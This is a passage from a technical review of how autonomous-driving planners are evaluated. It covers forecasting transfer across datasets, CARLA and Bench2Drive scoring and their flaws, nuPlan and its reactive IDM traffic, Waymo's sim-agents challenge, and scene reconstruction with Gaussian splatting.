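Testing on another organisation's recordings adds variety but reduces control. *HetroD* (2026), a benchmark of mixed traffic filmed by drones, found large performance drops when MTR and Wayformer moved between datasets, and attributed them mainly to the change in viewpoint, which a car's forecaster wouldn't face in a new city. *A Generalizable Physics-guided Causal Model for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that the same two models transferred fairly well between datasets recorded by cars.

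Training on several fleets seems to help. In *Closing the Loop*, Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues (2025) trained forecasters on four datasets, including Shifts, and tested them on nuPlan. Wayformer's best-of-6 ADE rose only from 0.50 to 0.57 metres, but nuPlan wasn't entirely new, since it and one of the training datasets both include Singapore. The error was 0.87 metres on 50 nuPlan scenes chosen for close interactions, so the type of scene mattered more here than the change of fleet.

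### When a wrong forecast leaves the plan unchanged

A two-metre forecasting error for a car driving away behind the ego vehicle can leave the plan unchanged, but the same error for a pedestrian at the kerb could cause a crash. *Rethinking Trajectory Forecasting Evaluation* (2021) raised this problem and proposed giving more weight to errors that affect planning. *What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?* (2023) later found a large disparity between forecasting accuracy on fixed recordings and driving performance.

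Bouzidi and colleagues tested the link by connecting forecasters to two planners on the 50 interactive scenes, with replayed traffic. The simpler planner uses only the most likely forecast for each road user. It scored 0.697 out of 1 both with MTR and with a crude method that extrapolates current motion. Even perfect forecasts raised its score only to 0.746. With AutoBot, which was far more accurate than the crude method, the planner scored 0.585, probably because the forecasts changed from moment to moment and made it keep changing course.

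The second planner, which prepares for several possible futures, scored 0.818 with MTR and 0.850 with a version of MTR that had 86% fewer parameters and was slightly less accurate on familiar data. These differences are uncertain because, with 50 scenes, one collision changes the collision rate by two percentage points.

SafeShift and ControlledShifts partly answer the objection by selecting scenes for their safety relevance and reporting collisions as well as distance. But these collisions are between a forecast and a recording, so no planner has had the chance to react. Forecast accuracy does matter up to a point. The second planner did better with every neural network than with the crude method, and its driving held up until forecast errors reached about 1.3 metres. DIM's error rose from 0.73 to 0.92 metres in the withheld Shifts cities, which would still be below that level, although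 the two studies used different scenes and forecast lengths.

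## The case for driving in a synthetic world: CARLA and Bench2Drive

When a planner's forecast path collides with a car in a recorded drive, the planner has had no chance to brake. In a closed-loop simulator, the planner can brake, and whether it does affects the situation it faces next. If it turns late for a parked van, it has to continue from there with less room, so state drift can build up.

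Closed-loop tests with real cars would expose the same errors, but it would be irresponsible to send a child into the road to check whether a planner brakes. A simulator can stage that event, including the collision if the planner fails, and repeat it with another planner, at night or in fog. In the project notes for its *Bench2Drive* benchmark, the research group Thinklab-SJTU called for an end to open-loop planning scores on nuScenes.

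How closely repeated runs of a test match depends partly on the planner. In *Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring*, Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues (2026) ran two privileged planners through the same hard-braking event three times each. PDM-Lite, which follows hand-written rules, drove at identical speeds every time. Think2Drive, which was trained by reinforcement learning, drove at different speeds between runs, with an average standard deviation of 3 metres per second.

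### How CARLA produces a test

CARLA is an open-source simulator that draws artificial towns with a game engine. Its developers run a public competition, the CARLA Leaderboard, and many research groups use the simulator for their own benchmarks.

A test starts with a map of a town and a route through it. The planner receives the route as a list of points, each with one of six commands, such as "turn left at the intersection" or "move one lane to the right". The points can be hundreds of metres apart. According to CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0*, a planner in the sensor-only competition can use up to eight cameras, two laser scanners and four radars, along with satellite positioning, a motion sensor and a speedometer. A separate competition adds a detailed map. Neither competition allows privileged planners.

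The test designers place scripted events along the route, such as a pedestrian stepping out when the ego vehicle reaches a certain point or an emergency vehicle approaching from behind. They also set the weather and time of day. Reactive background traffic fills the rest of the road.

The drive then proceeds in steps, typically of 0.05 seconds, so a 15-second drive takes 300 steps. At each step, CARLA generates sensor data for the car's current position, the planner responds, and CARLA moves the car and everyone else before generating the next sensor data. CARLA ends the route early if the car strays more than 30 metres from it or takes no action for 180 simulated seconds.

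In CARLA's usual synchronous mode, the simulation pauses until the planner responds, so a slow planner is not penalised for the delay. *ROSE-Drive* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a median computing time of 521 milliseconds for SimLingo, a planner built on a language model, when it writes out its reasoning. A real car travelling at 10 metres per second would cover 5.2 metres in that time.

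### Scoring a drive with two mistakes

CARLA's main measure is the Driving Score. In version 2.0 of the leaderboard, the formula for one route is:

Driving Score = R × p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × …

R is the percentage of the route completed, and each p is the penalty factor for one infraction. Two infractions of the same kind count twice. The competition result is the average over all routes. Version 2.1, described in CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1*, replaces the factors with coefficients:

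Driving Score = R / (1 + c₁ + c₂ + c₃ + …)

| Infraction | Factor p (version 2.0) | Coefficient c (version 2.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Collision with a pedestrian | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Collision with another vehicle | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Collision with a static object | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Running a red light | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Failing to yield to an emergency vehicle | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Taking more than four minutes over a blocking event | 0.70 | 0.40 |
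| Running a stop sign | 0.80 | 0.25 |

Both versions also penalise a car for driving much more slowly than nearby traffic, with a check after each quarter of the route. Distance driven off the road earns no credit.

Suppose a planner completes a route but hits one vehicle and runs one red light. Under version 2.0 it scores 100 × 0.60 × 0.70, or 42. If it had committed the same infractions but got stuck after 80% of the route, it would have scored 33.6. Under version 2.1, the completed drive scores 100 / (1 + 0.70 + 0.40), or 47.6.

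A planner that drives the first 42% of the route perfectly and then stops for good also scores 42 under version 2.0, even though it has hit nobody. Bench2Drive therefore also reports the success rate, the share of routes that the planner finishes without an infraction. Neither drive would count as a success. Impact speed doesn't affect either measure, so a slow scrape counts as much as a violent crash of the same kind.

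### Why long routes push scores towards zero

Because each collision with a vehicle multiplies the score by 0.60, a planner can score higher on a long route by stopping early than by finishing. For example, a route might have 50 evenly spaced scripted events, and a planner might hit another vehicle in one of every five. If it drives the whole route, it has ten collisions and scores 100 × 0.60¹⁰, or about 0.6 out of 100. If it stops for good after the tenth event, it has completed 20% of the route with two collisions and scores 20 × 0.60², or 7.2.

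| Scoring rule | Drives the whole route (10 collisions) | Stops after a fifth of it (2 collisions) |
|---|---|---|
| Version 2.0 | 0.6 | 7.2 |
| Version 2.1 | 12.5 | 8.3 |

CARLA's developers write that they changed the scoring formula in March 2025 because participants had learned to look for the best moment to stop instead of trying to finish the route. In the invented example, finishing now scores higher than stopping. The developers advise against comparing scores from the two versions.

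The old formula also makes long-route scores sensitive to luck. If the same planner had nine collisions instead of ten, its score would rise by two thirds, from 0.6 to 1.0. And a planner that gets stuck at the third event never reaches the other 47, so its score doesn't measure how it would have handled them.

### Bench2Drive's short routes

In response, *Bench2Drive* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2024) split the test into 220 routes of about 150 metres, each built around one event. There are 44 types of event, such as a car cutting in or a blocked lane, and each type has five routes in different places and weather. If the invented planner drove 50 short routes with one event each, it would score 60 on ten of them and 100 on the other forty, for an average of 92 and a success rate of 80%.

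Short routes make it easier to find out what a planner does badly. For example, a planner that fails all five routes with a blocked lane has a problem with blocked lanes. The evidence for each type of scenario is still limited, because each failure lowers that type's success rate by 20 percentage points.

Bench2Drive also comes with training data, so that groups can compare methods trained on the same recordings. Think2Drive collected the data by driving through the same 44 types of event, and according to *Hydra-NeXt* (2025) it contains two million frames. However, some of the strongest recent planners train on other CARLA data, so differences in their scores can come from the data as well as the method.

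On short routes, a planner can earn a high Driving Score while crashing often. The invented planner scores 92 but hits a vehicle in a fifth of its events. *LEAD* (Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues, 2026) reports that a real planner, TransFuser v6 (TFv6), scores 95 on Bench2Drive, 62 on Longest6 v2, which has longer routes, and 15 on validation routes in a CARLA town called Town13. The three tests differ in more than length, but a score of 95 on Bench2Drive clearly doesn't mean that the planner can drive across a simulated town. *CLEAR* (2026) compared planners on Longest6 v2 and found that none of the earlier methods completed a single route successfully. Reinforcement learning then improved the planners on every measure.

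### Two sets of rules and the leading scores

Papers test planners on Bench2Drive under two different sets of rules. CARLA's version 2.0 rules include a penalty for driving too slowly in the Driving Score. In August 2024, Thinklab removed that penalty from Bench2Drive and began reporting speed separately as "efficiency", which compares the ego vehicle's speed with that of surrounding traffic. It also doubled the time limit from 2,000 simulation steps (100 seconds) to 4,000 (200 seconds).

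The same planner usually scores higher under Bench2Drive's own rules than under CARLA's. Wang and colleagues report that Hydra-NeXt, a planner that ranks many candidate paths, scores 73.86 under Bench2Drive's rules and 65.89 under CARLA's. In their tables, VAD, an end-to-end planner often compared with UniAD, beats UniAD under CARLA's rules (39.42 to 37.72) but trails it under Bench2Drive's (42.35 to 45.81). The rules may not be the only reason, because Thinklab had just corrected the position of the rear camera in both planners' test code and reassessed them at about the same time.

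The highest scores by November 2026 came from ROSE-Drive, a system that Huang and colleagues built around existing planners. A language model identifies the situation, such as a merge or an obstacle in the lane. Purpose-built driving skills then take over part of the task, such as controlling speed, while the learned planner may keep steering. A safety filter checks the final commands. With the AutoMoT planner, ROSE-Drive succeeded on 92.73% of the original Bench2Drive routes and scored 97.71, slightly above the 97.02 scored by the privileged planner PDM-Lite. Huang and colleagues presumably used Bench2Drive's rules, since they compared their results with scores from its leaderboard.

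Huang and colleagues developed ROSE-Drive partly on the benchmark's own routes, using AI coding agents to study failures and revise the skills. They also tested an early version on 220 new routes before making any changes for them, which is a better guide to its ability. On these routes, AutoMoT alone scored 84.3 and succeeded on 66.4%. With ROSE-Drive, it scored 95.1 and succeeded on 88.6%. Further revisions raised the score to 97.66. The new routes contain the same 44 types of event as the originals, whereas Fail2Drive, another CARLA benchmark, adds 17 others.

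They also kept the 36 Longest6 routes out of development. The final system raised AutoMoT's score on those routes from 25 to 52. It covered 91% of the route distance, so most of the missing points came from infractions rather than from getting stuck.

The best system succeeds on 92.73% of the 220 original routes and fails the other 16. Bench2Drive is close to saturated as a ranking of Driving Scores, but 16 failures in 220 drives of about 150 metres each would be alarming in a real car, even though every route contains a difficult event.

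### A comfort score that rewarded standing still

A simulator can test a planner fairly only if the surrounding software works as intended. *Comfortably Stuck* (Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues, 2026) audited that software and found faults in Bench2Drive's comfort score and in the way it guides planners along a route. The team comes from BMW, the Technical University of Munich and TU Wien.

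Bench2Drive's comfort score checks six quantities, including acceleration, jerk and how fast the car turns, against limits from nuPlan that are based on human driving. Bench2Drive divides each drive into one-second segments and counts a segment as comfortable if all six quantities stay within their limits throughout. The route's score is the percentage of comfortable segments.

Almost every segment in which the car moved failed the checks because of several programming errors. The code used a rate of ten measurements a second, but CARLA records twenty. It compared turning rates in degrees with limits in radians, which differ by a factor of about 57. It also used the turning rate in place of turning acceleration, and smoothed the data over too short a period, which left noise that looked like jerk.

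A stationary car passes all six comfort checks. If a car fails the checks throughout 20 seconds of driving and then waits for 30 seconds behind a van it can't get past, its comfort score is 60. If it had overtaken the van and finished after 20 seconds, it would have scored 0.

Aghajanzadeh and colleagues ran eight planners on all 220 routes. The correlation between the comfort score and the share of time spent stationary was 0.97, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 is none. Correcting the programming errors lowered it only to 0.66, because the score still counted a comfortable segment for every second a car was stopped. They therefore divided each route into 100 equal stretches of road and checked whether the car drove comfortably through each one. Stopping adds nothing to this score, and the correlation fell to 0.06.

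| Planner | Time stationary (%) | Original comfort | Corrected comfort | Driving Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAD | 47.64 | 45.95 | 37.21 | 46.18 |
| UniAD | 45.67 | 39.28 | 72.93 | 37.58 |
| SimLingo | 32.16 | 31.71 | 25.86 | 87.68 |
| CaRL (privileged) | 24.76 | 22.81 | 71.84 | 81.82 |
| Orion | 23.07 | 14.76 | 75.98 | 75.33 |
| PDM-Lite (privileged) | 20.43 | 22.77 | 35.82 | 96.59 |
| TFv6 | 19.83 | 19.58 | 29.20 | 94.47 |
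| SparseDriveV2 | 7.08 | 7.75 | 50.28 | 87.17 |

SimLingo drops from third to last for comfort, and SparseDriveV2 rises from last to fourth. UniAD stays second, so a planner that often gets stuck can still drive smoothly while it is moving.

Aghajanzadeh and colleagues designed the new score to remove the effect of standing still, so the fall to 0.06 doesn't prove that it measures comfort well. They acknowledge this and offer a separate check. Fast driving should be less comfortable, and the corrected score does fall as efficiency rises. The correlation is −0.69, which is borderline with only eight planners. The original score's correlation was −0.41, which could easily be chance.

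The correction also removes an apparent conflict between comfort and good driving. Planners with higher Driving Scores had scored lower on the original comfort metric, which suggested that difficult events require harsh manoeuvres. The team found no such relationship when it compared planners at the same speed using the corrected score, though the sample was too small to rule out a weaker one.

In their later work on speed scoring, Aghajanzadeh and colleagues left out Bench2Drive's comfort score. Other papers still report it, including *Learning Agent-Centric Vision-Language-Action World Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026), which used the official code.

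### When the controller overrules the planner

The second fault affects the Driving Score itself. Bench2Drive's default controller converts a planner's waypoints into a steering angle. It calculates one angle towards a point about four metres along the planner's path and another towards a target point on the route. If the route angle is smaller, or if the car is following its path poorly, the controller uses the route angle and discards the planner's steering.

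This was meant to steady the car on straight roads and help with sudden turns, but in some scenarios the controller overrode the planner in more than half of all steps. Overriding can correct the course of a car that is drifting out of its lane, which hides the state drift that closed-loop testing is supposed to reveal. It can also cause a crash. A planner that swerves left around the parked van needs a large steering angle, but the target point lies almost straight ahead, so the controller may use the smaller angle and steer the car towards the van.

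Aghajanzadeh and colleagues switched off this replacement and retested UniAD and VAD on Dev10, a subset of ten Bench2Drive routes that Thinklab recommends for quick experiments during development. UniAD's Driving Score fell from 53.42 to 19.76, and its success rate fell from 30% to zero. VAD's Driving Score hardly changed, from 52.37 to 52.49.

A driver that ignored every sensor, held a constant 5 metres per second and steered towards the target point scored 48.57 and succeeded on two of the ten routes. Under the default rules, two of the best-known end-to-end planners scored less than five points higher.

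The target point was usually about 5 metres ahead of the car in the training data, but the median distance in UniAD's tests was 64.6 metres. A planner could also receive a turn command at a different place than in training. After the team brought the target closer, with the steering replacement still off, UniAD's score rose to 26.06 and VAD's to 59.32.

Ten routes are a small sample. Each contributes at most 10 points to the average, and one vehicle collision on an otherwise perfect route lowers the average by 4. VAD's gain of about 7 points could come from a single route, but at least four routes must have become worse to produce UniAD's loss of almost 34 points.

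The effect appears smaller on the full benchmark. With both corrections, UniAD scored 37.58 on all 220 routes in the audit, compared with 45.81 on the *Bench2Drive* leaderboard. VAD scored 46.18, compared with 42.35. The comparison is rough because different groups ran the tests, but UniAD lost about 18% of its published score on the full set, compared with half on the ten routes. The audit's conclusion that UniAD's standing is largely a product of the test software is therefore too strong. Its finding that the default rules can rank the wrong planner higher is better supported, since VAD also overtakes UniAD on the full set.

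The steering fault doesn't undermine the high scores of TFv6, SimLingo or SparseDriveV2, because only two of the eight planners in the audit, UniAD and VAD, use the default controller. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues did not check whether the other six received target points at distances unlike those in their training data.

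## The case for simulating traffic from real logs: nuPlan and Waymax

CARLA's test designers draw the towns and script the events, so a planner faces only situations they thought to include. A closed-loop test can instead start from a recording of real traffic, which supplies real streets and the starting positions and speeds of everyone nearby. The planner then controls the car, so its errors can build up as they do in CARLA.

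Recordings also capture local habits that few people would script. The nuPlan recordings include double parking in Boston, unusual left-turn customs in Pittsburgh and crowded casino entrances in Las Vegas. *NuPlan* (2021) proposed the benchmark because earlier ones tested forecasts instead of driving towards a goal. *Towards learning-based planning* (Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues, 2024) describes the full version, with 1,282 hours of human driving from those three cities and Singapore. The dataset excludes night driving and heavy rain, which would have made the labels less reliable.

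### One nuPlan run

A run starts at a chosen moment in a recording, such as the beginning of a left turn, and lasts 15 seconds. Software sorted the recordings into 73 types of situation, and the 2023 nuPlan competition used 14 of those types.

The planner receives a lane map, a route, the states of the traffic lights, and the position, size and speed of each recorded object, with two seconds of history. The standard test has no camera images, so every planner is privileged. The planner returns a path for the next few seconds, and a controller steers a simple model of the car along it, as in NAVSIM. Here, though, the car follows the path for only a tenth of a second before the planner receives everyone's new positions and plans again, and this cycle runs 150 times.

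nuPlan lets researchers choose replayed or reactive traffic. Even in the reactive version, pedestrians and cyclists follow their recorded tracks and do not react to the ego vehicle, because the developers found their behaviour too hard to model.

The object data are better than a real car would have, because the labelling software could use later frames as well as earlier ones. When Karnchanachari and colleagues added realistic errors to the objects' positions and sizes, the score of UrbanDriver, a planner trained by imitation, fell only from 0.67 to 0.64. However, they did not remove any objects, and missing a pedestrian entirely is a much more serious error than placing her 20 centimetres too far left. The traffic-light data are less reliable. The software infers the lights' colour from how cars move, and it was right for 68.7% of the visible lights in a hand-labelled sample.

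### The closed-loop score

The score for one run is:

Score = M × (5 × TTC + 5 × P + 4 × L + 2 × C) / 16

TTC (time to collision) and C (comfort) are each 1 or 0, as in the PDM Score. P is the ego vehicle's progress along the route divided by the human driver's. L starts at 1 and falls with the size and duration of any speeding. M is the product of the multipliers for serious failures, and is 1 if there are no such failures.

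| Failure | Multiplier |
|---|---|
| At-fault collision with a vehicle, pedestrian or cyclist | 0 |
| At-fault collision with one object, such as a traffic cone | 0.5 |
| At-fault collisions with several objects | 0 |
| Leaving the drivable area | 0 |
| Driving 2 to 6 metres against oncoming traffic | 0.5 |
| Driving more than 6 metres against oncoming traffic | 0 |
| Making almost no progress | 0 |

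Suppose a planner covers 80% of the human driver's distance without speeding or getting too close to anyone, but brakes too sharply for comfort. It scores (5 + 4 + 4 + 0)/16, or 81 out of 100. Knocking over a cone as well halves the score to 41, and hitting a cyclist reduces it to 0. The benchmark averages the scores over all runs. The score has no term for running a red light. Karnchanachari and colleagues also acknowledge that it rewards conservative driving.

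nuPlan's standard split uses all four of its cities for both training and testing, but the same recordings can also test a planner in cities it wasn't trained on. Karnchanachari and colleagues trained UrbanDriver on Las Vegas alone and tested it in all four cities with reactive traffic. It scored 0.57 in Las Vegas, 0.50 in Boston, 0.32 in Pittsburgh and 0.18 in Singapore, where people drive on the left. Some of the drop could come from harder streets. The experiment didn't include a rule-based planner to show how difficult each city was.

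### The rule behind the reactive cars

The reactive cars in nuPlan stay on the centreline of their lane and set their acceleration with the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM):

acceleration = a × [1 − (v / v₀)^δ − (s* / s)²]

Here v is the car's speed, v₀ is its target speed on an empty road, and a is its maximum acceleration. The exponent δ determines how early the acceleration decreases as the car approaches v₀. The gap to the vehicle ahead is s, and the target gap is s*. On an empty road s is very large, so the last term is negligible and the car speeds up until it reaches v₀. When the gap is much smaller than s*, the last term dominates and the car brakes.

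In the standard form of the model, the desired gap depends on speed:

s* = s₀ + v × T + v × Δv / (2√(a × b))

The desired gap includes a distance s₀, which applies even at a standstill, and the distance the car covers in a following time T. The last term adds room when the car is closing in on the vehicle ahead at speed Δv, and b is a comfortable rate of braking.

Suppose a car follows 20 metres behind the ego vehicle at 10 metres per second, and its desired speed is 15. Let a be 1 and b be 2 metres per second squared, s₀ 2 metres, T 1.5 seconds and δ 4. If the ego vehicle also travels at 10 metres per second, s* is 17 metres and the follower accelerates at 0.08 metres per second squared, so its speed barely changes. If the ego vehicle slows to 5 metres per second, s* rises to 34.7 metres and the follower brakes at 2.2 metres per second squared.

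This prevents most of the rear-end collisions that replayed traffic causes. But an IDM car reacts only to what lies on its own path. It doesn't change lanes, move over for a cyclist or edge around a badly parked van. *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* (Montali, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) describes such rule-driven traffic as overly accommodating, and replayed traffic as far too aggressive because it never gives way.

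### PDM-Closed and its fifteen plans

*Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten et al., 2023) introduced PDM-Closed, a planner built from the IDM. NAVSIM later measured progress relative to PDM-Closed.

PDM-Closed first searches the lane map for a route and takes the centreline of the lanes on that route. It then makes fifteen proposals by combining five target speeds (20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of the speed limit) with three sideways positions (on the centreline, or a metre to either side). In each proposal, the IDM controls the speed. The planner forecasts the movements of other road users by projecting them forward at their current speed and direction.

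Next it simulates each proposal for four seconds, using the same kind of controller and car model as nuPlan, and scores the result for safety, progress, comfort and traffic rules. The best proposal becomes the plan, but if it would lead to a collision within two seconds, the car makes an emergency stop.

Suppose the parked van from the earlier example sticks a metre into the lane. The proposals on the centreline and to the right either hit the van or stop behind it. Some proposals to the left get past, so PDM-Closed chooses the best of those. If the van blocked the whole lane, none of the fifteen proposals would get past and the car would wait, because PDM-Closed does not change lanes.

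On Val14, a set of 1,118 nuPlan runs, PDM-Closed scored 93 with replayed traffic and 92 with reactive traffic. A planner using only the IDM scored 76 and 77. PlanCNN, the best learned planner in the comparison, scored 73 and 72.

Dauner and colleagues also won the 2023 competition against 24 other teams. Their entry included a neural network, but it adjusted only the part of the plan more than two seconds ahead, which nuPlan's controller does not use. The rules alone therefore determined how the car drove. The network was included to raise the open-loop score, which counted for a third of the result and often ranks planners differently from closed-loop driving.

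### Why rules won in 2023, and what has changed

State drift is one explanation, since the learned planners in the comparison imitated human drivers. A rule that steers back towards the centreline works equally well anywhere in the lane.

PDM-Closed was also well suited to nuPlan's test. Its internal score closely resembles nuPlan's, and it tests each proposed trajectory on nearly the same simulated car that nuPlan uses to execute it. nuPlan also supplies the accurate maps and object positions that PDM-Closed needs. A planner can handle most of the runs by following a lane behind other cars. Without any forecast of other road users, PDM-Closed still scored 86 with reactive traffic. Later benchmarks such as interPlan and Shift & Drift therefore use harder or less familiar scenes.

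Karnchanachari and colleagues also suggest that IDM traffic may give IDM-based planners an unfair advantage. That can't explain the win on Val14, where PDM-Closed did slightly better with replayed traffic than with IDM traffic.

Learned planners have since closed most or all of the gap. Flow Planner and the simulator-trained DriveMLP network both score just over 90 with replayed traffic, about three points below PDM-Closed's published result. *CarPlanner* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) reported the first planner trained by reinforcement learning to beat the best rule-based and imitation-trained planners on nuPlan. CarPlanner proposes a path for each combination of route and average speed, then selects one using learned scores and rules for safety, progress and comfort. Like PDM-Closed, it proposes paths and scores them, but its proposals are learned rather than fixed.

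### How learned traffic changes the ranking

*nuPlan-R* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2025) replaced the IDM cars with a diffusion model of traffic trained on recordings. The model starts with random paths and refines them into plausible ones. At each step, the simulator ranks the surrounding vehicles by their distance from the ego vehicle and by differences in speed and direction. The model controls the highest-ranked vehicles, and the rest replay the recording.

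The learned traffic is more like real traffic, including in how often vehicles leave the road. 4.8% of the learned vehicles did so, compared with 4.4% in the recordings (where some of the departures may be labelling errors) and none of the IDM cars. The same learned planner was in a collision in 2.3% of cases when driving among IDM cars and 1.5% when driving among learned ones.

The table compares nuPlan scores under the two traffic models, on a random selection of runs and on a selection of difficult ones.

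| Planner | Random runs, IDM traffic | Random runs, learned traffic | Hard runs, IDM traffic | Hard runs, learned traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed (rules) | 91.64 | 90.62 | 75.19 | 67.33 |
| IDM planner (rules) | 72.42 | 70.75 | 62.26 | 57.49 |
| Diffusion Planner (imitation) | 83.21 | 88.46 | 68.83 | 75.70 |
| PlanTF (imitation) | 78.86 | 84.98 | 60.34 | 73.41 |
| RasterModel (imitation) | 68.64 | 66.28 | 52.44 | 51.12 |
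| Recorded human path | 75.86 | 94.25 | 68.80 | 85.85 |

PDM-Closed still leads on the random runs, though by two points instead of eight, but Diffusion Planner and PlanTF both score higher on the hard runs. Most of the difference is in driving quality. PDM-Closed scored above zero in 80.9% of the hard runs, slightly more often than PlanTF (79.4%), but it scored above half on every core measure in only 46.7%, compared with 67.3% for PlanTF.

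Peng and colleagues conclude that nuPlan-R is a fairer test of how planners interact with others. It is certainly more realistic than IDM traffic, but it may be biased in the opposite direction. The traffic model learned from recordings of human drivers, as the imitation-trained planners did, and many of the more distant vehicles still replay the recording. Both favour a planner that does roughly what the human did. The recorded human path scores 17 to 18 points higher under the new traffic, which fits this explanation. The paper doesn't report planner scores with fully replayed traffic, which would have helped to separate the effect of greater realism from that of closeness to the recording. RasterModel, also a learned planner, does slightly worse in nuPlan-R, so learning alone doesn't guarantee a gain.

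### Waymax and the simulated-agents challenge

Waymo's Waymax simulator starts from recorded drives in the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, which SafeShift and ControlledShifts also use. Like nuPlan, it represents road users as moving boxes. It runs on graphics processors and similar chips, so it can run many simulations at once, which is particularly useful for reinforcement learning. Peng and colleagues group its built-in reactive traffic with nuPlan's because both follow rules. Researchers can also connect their own traffic models. Waymo's *sim agents* page has a tutorial on using Waymax to prepare entries for a public challenge that measures how realistic such models are.

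In that challenge, a model receives 1.1 seconds of recorded movement and a map. It then simulates the next eight seconds 32 times, for up to 128 vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians. Every tenth of a second, each simulated road user must respond to what the others have just done. Entrants must also control the ego vehicle separately from the rest of the traffic, so that someone could later insert a different planner.

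The challenge measures how likely the recorded behaviour would be if the 32 simulations were a fair sample of what might happen. A simulation does not have to match the recording exactly, because there are many realistic ways to cross a junction. The 2023 version used nine measures, including speed, distance to the nearest object, collisions and leaving the road.

To score one cyclist's speed, for example, the scoring software collects her simulated speeds from every moment of all 32 runs and sorts them into bins. For each moment of the recording, it finds the share of simulated speeds in the same bin as her real speed. If that share is 40% for half of the recording and 10% for the other half, the likelihood is the geometric mean, √(0.4 × 0.1) = 0.2. The software combines such likelihoods across road users and then takes a weighted average over the measures, which gives a realism score between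 0 and 1. In 2023, collisions and road departures had twice the weight of the other measures.

Even a perfect copy of the recording scores below 1, because the cyclist's speed changes over the eight seconds and 32 exact copies therefore still spread her speeds over several bins. Such copies scored 0.722 in 2023, which Montali and colleagues treat as a practical upper limit for that year's score. Road users who kept their speed and direction scored 0.287, and the winning model scored 0.645.

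Waymo changes the measures, weights or calculations every year, according to *Advancing Multi-agent Traffic Simulation via R1-Style Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025), so the 2023 limit doesn't apply to later results. The 2025 version added a measure of running red lights. *TrajTok* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2025) reported a score of 0.7852 on that version, and thirteen months later a comparison in *Controllable Sim Agents with Behavior Latents* (2026) listed SMART-R1 at 0.7855. TrajTok and SMART-R1 both build on SMART, a network that predicts each road user's next small movement much as a language model predicts the next word. The rule-based traffic simulator SUMO scored 0.653 on the 2024 version, according to *Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators* (2025).

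Developers now also train on the realism score itself. *RLFTSim* (Ahmadi, Schofield and colleagues, 2026) rewarded each simulation for how much it contributed to its group's score, and reported state-of-the-art realism. It used this reward instead of distance from the recorded path because a simulated driver in a near-collision shouldn't swing straight back to where the real driver was.

A high realism score doesn't guarantee sensible traffic. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), a SMART model had the highest realism score, 0.755, but it collided more often than a model that scored 0.725 and had learned mainly by driving among copies of itself. The recordings also contain errors. *Do LLM Modules Generalize?* (2025) describes a car that appears to hit the road edge because of faulty position data, so a simulated driver who avoids the edge loses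 points. A manual review found such cases in about 6% of scenes.

The score barely measures the rarest behaviour, which matters most for safety testing. The dataset contains few crashes or near-crashes, so a traffic model can score well without reproducing them. Some entrants in 2023 filtered out simulations with collisions. Montali and colleagues point out that this removes the distracted drivers who exist on real roads and whom a planner should be tested against.

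### Road users the recording car never saw

A driving log contains only what the recording car's sensors detected. Suppose that car waited behind a bus and never detected a cyclist hidden in front of the bus. If the planner under test overtakes, the simulated road ahead of the bus is empty, so the manoeuvre succeeds and earns full marks for progress. On the real street, the overtaking car would have encountered the cyclist. Canevaro and colleagues warn that driving through such falsely empty space makes planners look safer than they are.

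nuPlan's labelling software can follow a road user through a gap of up to two seconds, which helps with someone who passes briefly behind a van. It can't restore a person whom the sensors never detected. Reactive traffic doesn't help either, because it controls only the vehicles that are in the log. Drone recordings, like those in Shift & Drift, largely avoid the problem because the camera looks down on the whole street.

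Dauner and colleagues found that when a planner drives faster than the human did, objects can appear abruptly in front of the ego vehicle because it arrives before the recording car had detected them. The planner may then have to brake for a car that a real sensor would have picked up much earlier.

The Waymo challenge simulates only road users who are visible at the start, and nobody may enter or leave during the eight-second simulation. Montali and colleagues made this choice to keep the first version simple, but they say that planners must learn to be careful near hidden areas from which someone could emerge. Under this restriction, a planner that slows down beside a row of parked vans loses time and gains nothing, because no hidden child can step out from between them.

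## The case for rebuilding or generating real-looking scenes

nuPlan's standard test and Waymax supply no camera images, so neither can test an end-to-end planner that needs them. CARLA supplies images, but they look like a video game, and a planner trained on real streets may drive badly there simply because the pictures look strange. Recorded drives contain real images, but none from half a metre further right, where a planner that turns late for a parked van would need one.

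Researchers turn recordings into three-dimensional scenes, and software can render the view from any position in them. The planner can then drive through a reconstruction of a real street in a closed loop, and test designers can add a car that wasn't in the recording.

### How a recorded drive becomes a scene

Most recent simulators of this kind use 3D Gaussian splatting, which represents a street as millions of soft, semi-transparent blobs. Each blob has a position, a size, an orientation, an opacity and a colour that can change with the viewing direction. To draw an image, the software projects the blobs onto the camera's view and blends them from nearest to farthest. If the nearest blob covering a pixel is 60% opaque, it supplies 60% of that pixel's colour. If the next blob is 50% opaque, it supplies half of the remaining 40%, or 20%, and whatever lies further back supplies the rest.

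The blobs start as a rough guess at the street. The software draws the view from a position where the recording car took a photograph, compares the drawing with the photograph, and adjusts the blobs to reduce the difference. It repeats this across the whole recording.

A moving car gets its own group of blobs, which the software can shift, turn or delete as a unit. This works less well when the car is turned to show a side the cameras never captured, so Zhou, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *HUGSIM*, built more than 100 extra cars from photographs taken from all sides. They also put a soft shadow under each one, because inserted cars without shadows seem to float.

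Pedestrians are harder to reconstruct than vehicles because their bodies change shape as they walk. HUGSIM treats every moving object as rigid, which can blur pedestrians. NeuroNCAP, an earlier simulator, leaves them out of its collision scenarios. Neither is therefore much use for testing whether a planner brakes for pedestrians.

### Why the images get worse away from the recorded path

The photographs show only whether the scene looks right from where the car took them. A blob that forms part of a lane marking might float slightly above the road and still cover the correct pixels in every photograph. If the planner steers the car two metres to the left, the blob appears in the wrong place and the marking looks bent.

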